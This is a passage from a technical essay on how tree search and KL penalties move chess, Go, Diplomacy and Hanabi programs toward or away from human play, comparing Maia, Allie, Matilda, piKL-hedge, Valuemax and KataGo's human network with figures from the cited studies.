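With c = 1 and a prior of 1%, the wait is 25 simulations. At a prior of 1 in 10,000, the figure Google DeepMind gave for move 37, it is 250,000. The formula squares the prior, so the wait is 10,000 times as long for a move whose prior is 100 times smaller.

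Both figures are minimums, because rival moves also get bonuses. If a single rival holds all the rest of the prior, the waits become about 160 and 270,000 simulations. The first figure rises sharply because after 25 simulations the rival's bonus is still about 0.19, far more than the gap in value. The minimum wait is inversely proportional to the square of c, so AlphaGo's setting of 5 would cut the 250,000 to 10,000.

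One visit may not be enough, and the move's bonus halves after it. If the first evaluation happens to be 0.05 below the best rival, the second visit comes only once N has quadrupled, to 100 simulations for the 1% move and a million for the other.

The provisional value given to unvisited moves matters just as much as the prior, and programs set it differently. In Frankston and Howard's account of AlphaZero-style search, unvisited moves start at zero on a scale from −1 to 1. When every explored move is losing, zero is better than their values, so the search tries nearly every move. When the player is well ahead, zero is worse, so the search stays with the moves its prior suggests. The program that Grill and colleagues describe starts new moves at the lowest value in the tree. If that puts a move 0.5 behind on a scale from 0 to 1, the minimum waits grow to 2,500 and 25 million.

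Once the search has an accurate estimate of a move's value, the prior has little influence on whether a clearly better move ends up favored. If the rare move's prior drops from 1% to 0.01%, with the other two priors scaled up to keep the total at 100% and the values and N = 800 unchanged, the formula still gives the rare move 61%, compared with 62% before. A low prior therefore hurts a strong move mainly by keeping the search from exploring it.

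### What the other order of KL would do

Swap the two distributions in the penalty, so that the policy pays λ · KL(y‖prior), and the solution becomes

y(a) = prior(a) · exp(q(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of prior × exp(q/λ) over all the moves and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The two penalties give these policies in the three-move example, at the same values of λ as before:

| N that sets λ | Penalty KL(prior‖y), as in PUCT | Penalty KL(y‖prior) |
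|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.55, 0.42, 0.03 | 0.56, 0.42, 0.02 |
| 800 | 0.21, 0.17, 0.62 | 0.41, 0.47, 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.06, 0.05, 0.89 | 0.003, 0.013, 0.984 |

At N = 50 the two policies are almost the same, because KL divergence is nearly the same in either order when two distributions are close. At N = 800 their top moves differ. The exponential formula multiplies the rare move's odds relative to the favourite by exp(0.10/0.0352), or about 17, while the PUCT formula multiplies them by about 177.

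The reason is that KL(prior‖y) mainly penalizes giving up popular moves, while KL(y‖prior) mainly penalizes playing unlikely ones. For example, the PUCT policy at N = 800 puts 62% on a move that people play 1% of the time. Its KL(y‖prior) is 2.2 nats, nearly all because it plays the rare move so often. Its KL(prior‖y) is only 0.91 nats, because the two popular moves still have 38% between them.

By N = 10,000 the comparison has reversed, and the exponential policy is further from the prior than the PUCT policy, with a KL(search‖prior) of 4.5 nats versus 3.8. The PUCT penalty, KL(prior‖y), rises without limit as a popular move's share approaches zero, so that share can shrink only in proportion to 1/√N. The exponential policy's penalty increases little when a popular move is dropped, so the move's share shrinks exponentially in 1/λ.

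The prior also has a much longer-lasting hold on rare moves under the exponential formula. These are the values of N at which the best move reaches half of the probability, with the values fixed and known:

| Prior of the best move | Penalty KL(prior‖y), as in PUCT | Penalty KL(y‖prior) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 460 | about 2,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 480 | about 11,000 |

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on language-model training, shows that in the exponential case the best option is guaranteed at least half the probability once its lead in value, divided by λ, reaches ln((1 − prior)/prior). This threshold is 4.6 for a prior of 1% and 9.2 for a prior of 1 in 10,000. The PUCT penalty has no comparable logarithm, so the first column of the table hardly changes.

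The exponential formula gives the PUCT policy if each q is replaced with −λ · ln(α − q). *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) includes a reward transformation of this kind for language models. In the example at N = 800, the replacement increases the rare move's lead over the favourite from 0.10 to 0.18 and reduces the runner-up's lead from 0.02 to 0.008. In effect, the PUCT penalty exaggerates the best move's advantage and shrinks the differences among the other moves.

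The usual names for the two orders of KL divergence are unreliable because their meanings vary between papers. Grill and colleagues call KL(prior‖y) "reversed", while *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, calls it "forward" and the other order "reverse".

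## Whether search makes play less human

Search that moves play away from its human prior can bring it closer to real human play or take it further away. Many people assume that search makes play less human. In SoDesuNe's forum thread *Maia*, David Wu, who wrote the Go program KataGo and posts as lightvector, describes the search that programs do as "a highly imperfect model of how humans would read a position", and concludes that a network predicts people better without it. Wu also co-authored the study by Jacob and colleagues, in which a light search made chess and Go networks better at predicting people.

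### The Maia models

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced the Maia models and reported the result that lightvector was explaining. The models use the network design of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, but they were trained on human games from Lichess instead of games against themselves. There are nine models, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million games. Each model predicts both the next human move and who will win.

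The test positions came from 10,000 games in each band. Each model was most accurate at predicting the moves of players in or near its own band, with top accuracies from 50.8% for Maia1100 to 52.9% for Maia1900. Adding a tree search of only 10 simulations lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and more simulations made no further difference. The group therefore left search out, and Maia plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability.

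The same paper also found that deeper search can make an engine both stronger and more like people. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested Stockfish, which has no human prior, at different search depths. It predicted 1900-rated players best, and its accuracy on them fell from 39.1% at depth 1 to 35.4% at depth 5, but was 41.1% at depth 15. The strongest versions best predicted nearly every group of players, including weak ones.

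Stockfish starts so far from human play that it has a lot of room to get closer. The Maia models are already much closer. Even their worst result, 46% for Maia1900 predicting the moves of 1100-rated players, equals the best result for any version of Stockfish or Leela. The 10-simulation test is the relevant one for an imitation policy, and on its own it would support the common claim that search makes play less human.

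### A light search that predicts people better

Jacob and colleagues added a 50-simulation search to the published Maia networks, this time varying the exploration constant c. A high c keeps the search near the prior, and a low c lets it follow the value estimates. They did the same in Go with their own network, trained on about 73,000 professional games and tested on 6,500 more from 2015 and 2016. The table gives move-matching accuracy in percent, with each Maia model predicting players from its own rating band.

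| | Maia1100 | Maia1500 | Maia1900 | Go professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 57.8 |
| c = 10 | 51.2 | 52.7 | 53.6 | 58.1 |
| c = 5 | 51.3 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 58.3 |
| c = 2 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 54.3 | 58.5 |
| c = 1 | 49.5 | 51.9 | 53.8 | 58.1 |
| c = 0.5 | 47.4 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 57.1 |

Accuracy rises and then falls in all four columns. The standard error is about 0.1 points, so the gain for Maia1100 is barely detectable, while the 1.1-point gain for Maia1900 is far larger than the error. The networks that gain less from search also lose more by the bottom of the table. Maia1100 ends 3.7 points below its starting accuracy, and the Go network ends only 0.7 points below.

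The gains are small, especially compared with the change in playing strength. Jacob and colleagues played 1,000 games at each setting between the network with search and the network alone, for both Maia1900 and the Go model. They also measured log loss, where lower is better.

| | Maia1900: log loss | Maia1900: games won | Go: log loss | Go: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1.440 | – | 1.388 | – |
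| c = 10 | 1.429 | 72.2% | 1.362 | 73.2% |
| c = 5 | 1.422 | 79.5% | 1.359 | 80.5% |
| c = 2 | 1.418 | 88.0% | 1.362 | 87.6% |
| c = 1 | 1.443 | 92.2% | 1.391 | 94.6% |
| c = 0.5 | 1.529 | 94.4% | 1.478 | 96.4% |

(Draws count as half a win.)

At c = 1 both programs beat their versions without search in more than 90% of games, and their first choices still match more human moves. Log loss, however, is no better than without search in either game, as the difference of 0.003 is about the size of the largest standard error. At c = 2 both measures improve, and the program wins about 88% of its games, which is worth roughly 350 Elo points in chess.

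Log loss and drift from human play differ only by an unknown constant, so a change in one is an equal change in the other. The best setting reduces Maia1900's drift by 0.022 nats and the Go network's by 0.029. In the invented chess example at the start, a light search cut drift by about 0.3 nats, so the real effect has the same shape but is less than a tenth the size.

To smooth the searched policy for these log losses, Jacob and colleagues replaced the visit counts with the exact solution to Grill and colleagues' formula. They left out the extra visit that the formula adds for every move, because a Go position can have 362 legal moves and the added visits would have far outnumbered the 49 real ones.

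The winning percentages also depend on how moves were chosen. In these games both sides picked moves at random according to their probabilities, so the plain network played unlikely blunders as often as it predicted them. When both sides played their most probable moves more often, Maia1900 at c = 10 won only 62% instead of 72%, while the result at c = 1 hardly changed. More importantly, Jacob and colleagues didn't test the gain from search against human opponents. Maia1900 without search is hundreds of points weaker than the players it imitates, so a gain of 350 points against people would close much of that gap.

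Fifty simulations is also a very small search. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 per move in its training games. The prior's weight is roughly c/√N, so it is about the same in a search with c = 2 and 800 simulations as in one with c = 0.5 and 50. If that weight were all that mattered, Maia1900 at c = 2 would lose all of its gain by 800 simulations. But a longer search also produces better value estimates, which might predict strong players' moves better. The experiment varied c with a fixed number of simulations, so it can't separate the two effects.

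It is still odd that 10 simulations did so much damage in the original Maia test. A low c can't fully explain it, since Maia1100 lost less than 4 points even at c = 0.5. How the program values moves it hasn't visited may matter more. Jacob and colleagues gave unvisited moves the average value of the moves in that position. If a program instead values untried moves more highly than the ones it has tried, 10 simulations may go to 10 different moves, and choosing the most visited one is then close to random. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why extra simulations made no difference. The original result applies to one search setup, and the later experiments contradict it as a general rule.

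### Why a little search helps

Jacob and colleagues suggest that search helps because people look ahead too, and a network that picks a move in a single pass imitates this poorly. Three patterns in their results support this idea. The benefit grows with the players' rating, from 0.2 points for Maia1100 to 1.1 for Maia1900. It is also larger when a model predicts players stronger than those it was trained on, and it tends to be larger in slower games. For Maia1900, search added 0.8 points in three-minute games, 1.7 in ten-minute games and 2.2 in games with fifteen minutes plus fifteen seconds a move. The last figure has a standard error of nearly 0.6, so the overall trend is more reliable than the difference between any two adjacent time controls.

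The time-control result is the hardest of the three to explain without lookahead, because the players' ratings and the network stay the same while the thinking time changes. The other two results may instead have occurred because the networks were too small and search made up for it.

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026), a paper on predicting very strong players, compares two sizes of Maia-3, the newest model in the family, on the same positions and without search. For players rated 900 to 1200, the larger network scored 52.1% and the smaller one 51.9%. For players rated 2500 to 2800, the scores were 61.2% and 58.8%. A bigger network therefore helps most with strong players, as search does. The larger network may have learned to reproduce some of what those players calculate, in which case both explanations are partly right. Either way, a gain from adding search to Maia1900 may shrink on a better network.

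Research on human players doesn't settle the matter either. Carlson recalls the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's finding that chess masters calculate little more than weaker players do. In his account, the bigger difference is that masters see which moves deserve attention, then check a few of those deeply. If de Groot was right, search doesn't help by matching the number of positions strong players examine. It could still help by catching the mistakes that a player avoids after checking two or three candidates.

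There is more direct evidence that beginners look ahead, but not far. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented variations on games like tic-tac-toe and asked 238 people who was likely to win, before anyone had played. They built a model that looks one move ahead, chooses moves with some randomness, and simulates about six games to estimate who will win. It explained 81% of the variation in people's judgements across 121 games, close to the roughly 82% that any model could be expected to explain at most, given how much people disagreed.

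Models that searched more did worse. One that looked about five moves ahead with a more sophisticated evaluation explained 65%, and a Monte Carlo tree search explained 60%. Random play explained 47%, so some lookahead fits these people's judgements much better than none. The resemblance to the Maia results is suggestive, but these people were judging the fairness of a game they had never played, which is very different from a 1900-rated player choosing a chess move.

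### Why more weight on values then hurts

Below a certain c, the search starts to act on differences in value that people ignore or don't notice. In a hypothetical position, people choose equally often between two moves, but the search finds that one of them raises the chance of winning by five percentage points more than the other. Under the formula for the search policy, with 50 simulations, the search would choose the better move 53% of the time at c = 5, 58% at c = 2, and 76% at c = 0.5. If the players can't tell the moves apart, each reduction in c takes the search's play further from theirs.

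Stronger players presumably notice smaller differences, so the search can give its values more weight before it overshoots. This matches the table, where the best setting tested was c = 5 for Maia1100 and Maia1500, and c = 2 for Maia1900 and the Go professionals.

The two models that played matches both won more games at c = 0.5 than at any other setting. Their play was still getting stronger as their moves became less human. For these models, then, bad play caused by the search following errors in the value network can't be the main reason for the change.

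This search was unusually human in that its value estimates came from the results of human games. A search with machine-trained values like AlphaGo's might start to lose accuracy sooner, although accurate values are useful for the very best players.

### Engine evaluations and very strong players

Carlson's system, Matilda, uses Stockfish's evaluations to help predict human moves, not to choose moves to play. Maia-3 lists its 16 most likely moves, which include the human's move 99.7% of the time even for players rated above 3000. Stockfish scores each one. A small network then takes these scores and Maia-3's probabilities and adjusts the probability of each move. Carlson trained the network on human games to minimise log loss, so it learned from those games how much weight to give Stockfish's scores.

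On blitz games by Lichess players rated above 3000, Matilda's accuracy is 66.1%, compared with 60.1% for Maia-3 alone. Its log loss is 18.5% lower in relative terms.

Some of the improvement could have come from the extra training on strong players. To check, Carlson trained two smaller-scale versions on identical data, one with Stockfish's scores and one without. The version without scores improved on Maia-3 by only about half a percent. Adding the scores reduced log loss by a further 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000 and 9.6% for those above 3000. Scores from Leela, which uses Monte Carlo tree search, helped about as much as Stockfish's for players rated up to 3000 and somewhat less for those above.

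The benefit comes entirely from the roughly half of positions in which the player chose Stockfish's top move. It was largest, at 41%, where Maia-3's own first choice was a mistake of at least a pawn and the player found the best move instead. Where the player chose something other than Stockfish's top move, the scores made predictions about 4% worse. Matilda has learned to give more probability to the engine's move, which improves its predictions on average with players this strong. The gains are tiny in the first ten plies and much larger in the middlegame, so opening memorisation doesn't explain them.

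Carlson also tried evaluations from a deeper Stockfish search, which took about 15 times as much computation. Prediction accuracy stayed the same for players rated below 3000 and improved slightly for those above. So a very accurate evaluation doesn't in itself make predictions worse. Matilda can be more human with Stockfish's help because its training limits how strongly the scores affect its choices. In ordinary search, only c limits their effect, and it has the same value for an obvious recapture as for a subtle choice between two quiet moves. The 66.1% therefore isn't evidence that a program playing by search would resemble a 3000-rated human that closely.

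The chess result provides little evidence of the rating at which engine scores begin to help. Stockfish scored none of the blitz positions below 2800, and blitz makes up nearly all the data below that rating. Carlson reports gains of only about half a percent between 2500 and 2800, and the larger gains at 2800 coincide with the first scored blitz positions.

The other problem is cheating. Between 76% and 98% of the raw data above 3000 came from engine accounts or accounts that Lichess had marked for breaking its rules. Carlson removed these, leaving 105 players in the test for that band. Any undetected cheaters would make people look more like Stockfish than they are. But predictions improved for 91% of the 105 players, so a few cheaters can't explain the whole effect.

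In Go, Carlson used KataGo for both the human prior and the search, and again compared versions with and without the search scores. For amateurs, the scores made no measurable difference. Log loss changed by −0.12% at 5 to 6 dan and +0.04% at 7 dan and above, where positive numbers are improvements. For professionals, the scores reduced log loss by 1.8% in games from 2014 and 2015, and by 2.2% in games from 2025. These percentages are also relative changes in log loss. A 2% improvement here is about 0.03 nats, and does not directly measure how many more moves the system predicts correctly.

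That is very close to the 0.029 nats that Jacob and colleagues gained in professional Go with an ordinary search. The test games and methods differ, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the effect for professionals is real and small. The amateur result is less certain. KataGo searched each candidate move separately for the professionals, but for the amateurs it ran one shared search that reached only about a third of the candidates. The lack of benefit for amateurs may be partly because the other candidates had no scores.

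### A network that learned from search

AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games, gives a rougher idea of how search affects play when nothing keeps it close to human play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* compares two networks of the same design, one trained to predict moves from human games on the KGS server and the other trained on AlphaGo Zero's games against itself. The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play program beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

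Silver and colleagues took this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". The comparison of predictions used the networks without search, so it doesn't measure what search does to an imitation policy during a game. But search did shape the self-play network during training. For each move of its training games, the program ran 1,600 simulations starting from the network's probabilities. Training then moved the network towards the visit counts, and the updated network supplied the prior for the next round, so the prior that limits any single search changed from round to round.

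Even so, getting stronger made the program's play more human for a while, much as it did for Stockfish between depths 5 and 15. The program began with random moves and worked out many standard human ideas for itself, including five common corner sequences. After 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most was one that professionals also use. Later it preferred a variation that professionals hadn't known.

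Jacob and colleagues tested three KataGo networks, which also learned from self-play and range from strong amateur to superhuman strength. These networks matched about 35%, 43% and 43% of professional moves, compared with 57.8% for the network trained on professional games. Even the smallest gap, about 15 points, is far larger than the 0.7 points that the human-trained Go network lost with the most value-driven search tested. In the published tests, the source of a program's prior has affected how often it matches human moves far more than adding a short search has.

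### Whether professionals now play more like machines

Professionals have been studying Go programs since 2016, so some of the apparent success of search in Go might come from people copying machines.

The timing of the games makes it unlikely that the main results are due to professionals learning from strong programs. Jacob and colleagues tested their Go network on games from 2015 and 2016, when professionals had had little or no time to learn from AlphaGo. Carlson's games from 2014 and 2015 also predate AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, and the search scores helped there almost as much as in 2025, with a difference well within the margin of error. Professionals were therefore already finding moves that score well in a search, and that a plain network misses, before they had strong programs to learn from.

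Carlson's figures show a possible change in play. Professionals chose KataGo's top move in about 33% of the positions from 2014 and 2015, and in about 36% of those from 2025. The human prior, which takes the year of the game as an input, also predicted the later games more accurately (55.5%, compared with 52.1%). Professionals may play more alike because they study the same programs, or the network may just model recent play better. Each sample covers only about 120 players with a few games apiece, so a rise of three points could partly be due to which players were sampled. If the rise is real, it is modest for a decade in which every professional had access to a superhuman program.

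## Ways of keeping search close to human play

A designer who wants a strong program that still plays like a person can adjust how heavily the search weighs the human prior, how long it runs, and what kind of play its value estimates assume. In chess and Go, the exploration constant c sets the weight, and a moderate setting made some networks stronger and slightly better at predicting human moves. But c is specific to Monte Carlo tree search, which suits games where players take turns and can see the whole position, so other games need another way to set the weight.

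### A penalty for leaving the human policy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each in charge of a European power. They secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, then reveal them all at once. Normally they negotiate first, but in the "no-press" version they can communicate only through their orders. Ordinary tree search is unsound in Diplomacy because the best order depends on what the other players are choosing at the same moment.

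Jacob and colleagues designed an algorithm called piKL-hedge for games of this kind. It builds on an older method, Hedge, in which simulated players repeat the same turn many times and gradually favour the actions that have paid off. piKL-hedge changes what each player tries to maximise, to

payoff − λ · KL(policy‖human policy),

where the human policy is an imitation policy and λ sets the size of the penalty. The algorithm then works as follows.

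1. Each simulated player draws an action from its current policy.
2. Each player works out what every one of its own actions would have earned against the actions the others drew, and adds these payoffs to a running total S(a) for each action.
3. After t rounds, each player's new policy gives action a a probability proportional to exp[(η·S(a) + tλη·ln h(a)) / (1 + tλη)], where h(a) is the human policy's probability and η is a learning rate.
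4. After the last round, the program averages a player's policies from all the rounds and uses the average to choose its real move.

As t grows, the 1 in the denominator becomes negligible, and the exponent approaches the action's average payoff divided by λ, plus ln h(a). This gives prior × exp(q/λ), with the average payoff as q. Unlike in a single player's search, these payoffs depend on the other players, whose policies are changing by the same rule.

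In an invented example, people hold a unit in place 80% of the time and attack 20%. On a scale from 0 to 1, holding has an average payoff of 0.10 and attacking 0.14. With λ at 0.1, the algorithm attacks 27% of the time. With λ at 0.01, it attacks 93% of the time, and at 0.001 it almost always attacks.

Jacob and colleagues prove that, with a suitable learning rate, KL(average policy‖human policy) ends up no larger than D/λ, where D is an upper bound on the payoffs. This limit holds for any number of players, but it is loose. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the limit is 1,000 nats at λ = 0.001 and 10 nats at λ = 0.1, which is still more than the 9.2 nats for AlphaGo's move 37. A larger λ tightens the limit, but only experiments can show how human the play is.

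Their other theorem covers two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In these games, the average policies approach an approximate Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain much by changing only its own policy. The possible gain is at most λ times a constant, so a smaller λ makes the policies harder to exploit but ties them less closely to human play. The theorem doesn't apply to Diplomacy, which has seven players. The remaining guarantee for Diplomacy is that each player does nearly as well, on average and after the penalty, as it would have done with the best single policy in hindsight.

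### Results in Diplomacy and Hanabi

The Diplomacy program looks one turn ahead. It draws up to 30 likely actions for each player from the imitation policy, estimates the payoffs of their combinations with a value network trained on human games, and runs piKL-hedge on these estimates. The program can't play an action outside this list, however good the action is, so the list limits how far it can depart from the imitation policy even when λ is tiny.

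Jacob and colleagues checked the program's predictions against 226 human games. They measured its strength in 700 games for each setting, with one copy playing against six copies of the plain imitation policy. Seven equal players would each average 14.3% of the score. At λ = 0.1, the program matched human orders about as often as the imitation policy did and scored about 20%, or 1.4 times that average. At λ = 0.001, it was stronger but less accurate, though it still beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and about 6% in accuracy. Two earlier programs trained by self-play matched only 29.1% and 37.8% of human orders.

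The group also ran games with all seven players drawn at random from a pool of eight programs.

| Program | Average score |
|---|---|
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.001 | 32.9% |
| RMBot (same networks, search without a penalty) | 31.3% |
| BRBot | 16.1% |
| SearchBot (similar to RMBot, older networks) | 13.4% |
| Imitation policy, no search | 7.9% |
| Blueprint | 4.9% |
| DipNet RL | 4.7% |
| DipNet | 3.7% |

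piKL-hedge came first, but its lead over RMBot is only 1.6 points, and each of the two scores has a standard error of 0.7. RMBot already has nearly all of the advantage over SearchBot, so most of that advantage probably comes from better networks and not from the penalty. This pool also tested the λ = 0.001 version, which isn't the one that predicts people best.

The penalty didn't reduce playing strength. A chess player who always makes the objectively best move doesn't need to know anything about the opponent, but in Diplomacy an attack on a defended province usually needs support from another unit, which may belong to another player. A program that plans as if its neighbours will find some clever equilibrium will wrongly predict when they are going to help, and its own orders may look hostile or senseless to them. piKL-hedge applies the penalty to every simulated player, so it plans against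 neighbours who behave roughly as people do. Jacob and colleagues also cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning, starting from an imitation policy, led to a breakdown in cooperation.

Partners matter even more in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Jacob and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the human policy to SPARTA, an existing search method. The resulting program predicted human moves at least as well as imitation alone and played much better.

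Jacob and colleagues put the KL terms in the opposite order from the PUCT rule, mainly because this made the mathematics and programming easier. They write that in their experiments, the exact form of the penalty mattered less than having a reasonable one.

In Diplomacy, the version with a large λ matched people best but gained less strength from search. Unlike in chess and Go, no setting predicted people's moves clearly better than the imitation policy did. The accuracy figures also score each unit's order separately, in positions from human games, so they don't measure whether the program keeps an alliance for as long as a person would or betrays a neighbour at a similar moment.

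Like c, λ gives the prior the same weight in every position. Carlson's Matilda instead learned from human games how far engine scores should shift each prediction. Its adjustments start at zero, so before training it reproduces the human model exactly. The method requires collecting engine scores for millions of positions. Carlson's accuracy results are for predicting single moves, not for playing games.

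### Searching longer where people think longer

People spend more effort on some moves than on others. They recapture a piece almost instantly and may then spend a minute on the next decision. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built this habit into a chess program called Allie.

Allie is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and it reads a game as a sequence of moves. It also receives both players' ratings, so it can adjust its play to a given level. Its developers trained it on 91 million blitz games from Lichess to predict the next move, how many seconds the player would think about it, and who would win. The predicted thinking times correlate fairly well with the real ones (r = 0.70), although they tend to be too short.

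Before each move, Allie multiplies the predicted human thinking time by a constant and runs that many simulations. Zhang and colleagues set the constant so that the average was 50. A position where people would think four times as long as usual gets about 200 simulations. With N simulations, the prior's weight is roughly c/√N, so it counts about half as much there as in an average position. Allie thus stays closest to its imitation policy on moves that people would play quickly.

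Zhang and colleagues tested Allie in 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. They grouped the opponents into 200-point rating bands, used the results to calculate Allie's performance rating against each band, and compared it with the opponents' own rating. The gap between the two ratings would be zero for a program that perfectly matched its opponents' strength.

| | Average gap | Largest gap | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
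|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, 50 simulations every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, simulations set by thinking time | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

(The Maia row uses whichever Maia model was closest to the players' rating.)

Allie's imitation policy alone was far too weak for strong opponents. With the rating input set to 2500, always playing the most likely move raised its performance against 2500-rated players only to 2260. Search with 50 simulations per move did better, and adaptive search, which keeps the same average but varies the number of simulations with thinking time, added another 210 points. Against 1100-rated players, however, search widened the gap. Allie performed 34 points above them without search and 96 points above them with adaptive search.

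Search hardly changed how often Allie chose the human's move, from 55.7% without search to 55.9% with either kind of search. Adaptive search predicted people's moves better than the plain policy only for players rated 2300 and above. So two programs can match human moves equally often and still differ by 210 points in performance against strong players. A few decisive moves per game can account for such a difference while barely changing an average over hundreds of thousands of positions.

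The rating comparison covers whole games, but it only measures whether Allie wins as often as a person would, so it doesn't show that Allie plays like one. Allie also resigns much as people do. It was ready to resign in 86.4% of the positions where the human resigned and in 0.1% of those where the human played on.

The best evidence of how a whole game feels comes from a survey of Allie's opponents. Many were positive, and some said that it felt like playing a person. But players repeatedly complained about blunders late in the game and about long pauses when there was only one sensible move. They all knew that they were facing a program, which may have influenced their answers. Despite the complaints about late blunders, Allie matches human moves more often towards the end of a game. This could happen if late positions include many with obvious moves, which raise the average, and a few difficult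 ones that Allie gets badly wrong.

Small departures from human play also add up. The KL(search‖prior) for a whole game is the sum of the values for each move, averaged over the games the search would play. A divergence of 0.05 nats per move is hard to notice in a single position, but it totals 2 nats after 40 moves. A typical sequence of the search's moves would then be about seven times as likely under the search as under the prior. Move-matching tests don't measure this accumulation because they take each position from a human game, so the program's earlier choices never affect the later positions.

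Allie's method also needs good data on thinking time. Nearly all online games are fast, and Zhang and colleagues used only blitz games, so they did not test whether the method works in slow games, where people calculate more.

### Whose play the values assume

Allie learned its value estimates from the results of human games, as the Maia models did, so the estimates predict the result if people play on from the position. An engine like Stockfish instead estimates the result if both sides play almost perfectly. A search can choose different moves depending on which kind of estimate it maximises.

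In the opening position used as an example earlier, the recapture 5...Nxd5 is worse for Black than 5...Na5 if White is sure to find the knight sacrifice on f7. Suppose, using invented percentages, that club players find it only 30% of the time, and that Black scores 35% when they find it and 60% when they don't. The recapture is then worth 0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 60 = 52.5%. If Black scores 48% after 5...Na5, which leaves Black a pawn down in a complicated position, the recapture has the higher value under human play. 5...Na5 becomes the better move once White finds the sacrifice more than 48% of the time, so a club player and a master could get different recommendations in the same position.

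Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, tested this idea as a way to help people. Their assistant replaces a player's move, and the player then continues alone. If the assistant can step in only once, the best replacement is by definition the move with the highest value given how that player will play afterwards. The group calls this rule Valuemax. To estimate the values, they trained a network on 256 million positions from Lichess blitz games, with the players' ratings as an input.

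In simulations, the network played out games from 100,000 positions at each of five rating levels. At every level, it won more often when one move was replaced with Valuemax's choice than with Stockfish's. The advantage was over 2 percentage points for 800-rated players and about 0.3 for 2400-rated ones. Stronger players are better at following up an engine's move, so the two rules differ less. The test favours Valuemax, though, because the same network chose Valuemax's moves and played the rest of the game.

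Narayanan and colleagues avoided part of that problem by studying real players. They recruited 20 people, who played 600 games against the network. Each game started just after a move chosen by Valuemax, Stockfish or the human policy. Below a rating of 2000, Valuemax did significantly better than the other two, and at the lowest level the differences exceeded 35 percentage points. Among the strongest players, it did no better than Stockfish.

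These large effects don't apply to ordinary positions, because the group chose 100 positions where they predicted that Valuemax would win at least 20 percentage points more often than either alternative. Differences of one or two points would have taken tens of thousands of games to detect. Among the strongest players, the group found no advantage over Stockfish, which suggests that the network underestimated how well these players could follow up an engine's move.

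Values learned from people are less suitable for a program that plays every move itself. When Narayanan and colleagues let the assistant step in repeatedly, Valuemax stayed ahead of Stockfish until it was replacing about half of the moves of 800-rated players, but only about 5% of the moves of 2400-rated players. Beyond those points Stockfish's moves won more often, because Valuemax chose moves as if a person would play the next one, even as the assistant became more likely to play it. A program playing alone makes all of its side's moves, so values learned from people underrate what it can do next, though they may still describe its opponent well.

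Valuemax can choose moves unlike a person's even though it uses human values, because it always picks the highest-valued move, even if players at that level almost never find it. The human study used positions where Valuemax did much better than those players' usual play. A designer who wants human-like moves therefore still needs to give weight to the prior. Narayanan and colleagues measured results over the rest of each game, not likeness to people. Their rule also gives up objective soundness, since a move that works against club players may lose to a stronger opponent.

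### KataGo's two networks

KataGo lets users combine a human prior with the values of its main network, which learned from self-play. The prior comes from a second network, released in July 2024, that predicts human moves. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, that network learned from many games by players of all ranks and from different periods.

The user chooses whom the second network imitates, by rank or, for professionals, by year. The developer's announcement, *KataGo v1.15.x*, gives a range of years going back to 1800 and describes a sharp change in how professionals used the early corner invasion between 2017 and 2018, just after AlphaGo. A designer can therefore measure drift from human play against a chosen population rather than an average over a century of games.

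KataGo normally runs its human network alongside its main one. The release notes for version 1.15.0 include a configuration that imitates 5-kyu players, who are intermediate amateurs, and describe other settings that make the program play in a human style "but still at a strong level". According to the notes, the human network without search is less accurate for high-ranked players, who read ahead.

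The search uses both networks to choose which moves to explore. The user can set the proportion of visits on which it follows the human network's suggestions. Notes for KataGo's later versions call some of these visits "weightless". These visits count towards the search's limit but, judging by the name, their results aren't included in the position's average value. If so, the search can explore a common human mistake without the mistake lowering that average.

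AlphaGo played the move with the most visits, since its search gave visits mainly to moves that looked good. With KataGo's human-style settings, a move may have many visits only because people like to play it. KataGo therefore reports how many visits its search rule would give a move separately from how many the resulting position received. The two numbers used to be nearly identical, but with some of these settings they differ greatly.

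The blend takes more tuning than a single exploration constant. Giving the main network's judgement more influence makes play stronger but risks moves that are less human. The release notes give no measurements of this trade-off and describe the human network as largely untested at the time.

Hsueh and Ikeda (2024) studied how to choose moves from the human network's probabilities. Programs commonly either play the most likely move or pick at random in proportion to the probabilities. They found that a setting between the two came closer to the strength they wanted. Besides move matching and the probability of the human's move, they measured how far each stone was from the one played just before it. Adjusting the network's probabilities for this distance made its play more human-like. The distance measure uses only two consecutive moves, but it can detect a program that jumps around the board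 in a way people don't, even if each move is plausible by itself.

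## Best-of-n sampling from a language model

A language model learns to write much as AlphaGo's supervised network learned to play. The network takes part of a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and training raises the probability of the token the writer used. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because people wrote most of the training text, a model with only this training is an imitation policy. Like the chess and Go policies, it averages over many people and learns their mistakes.

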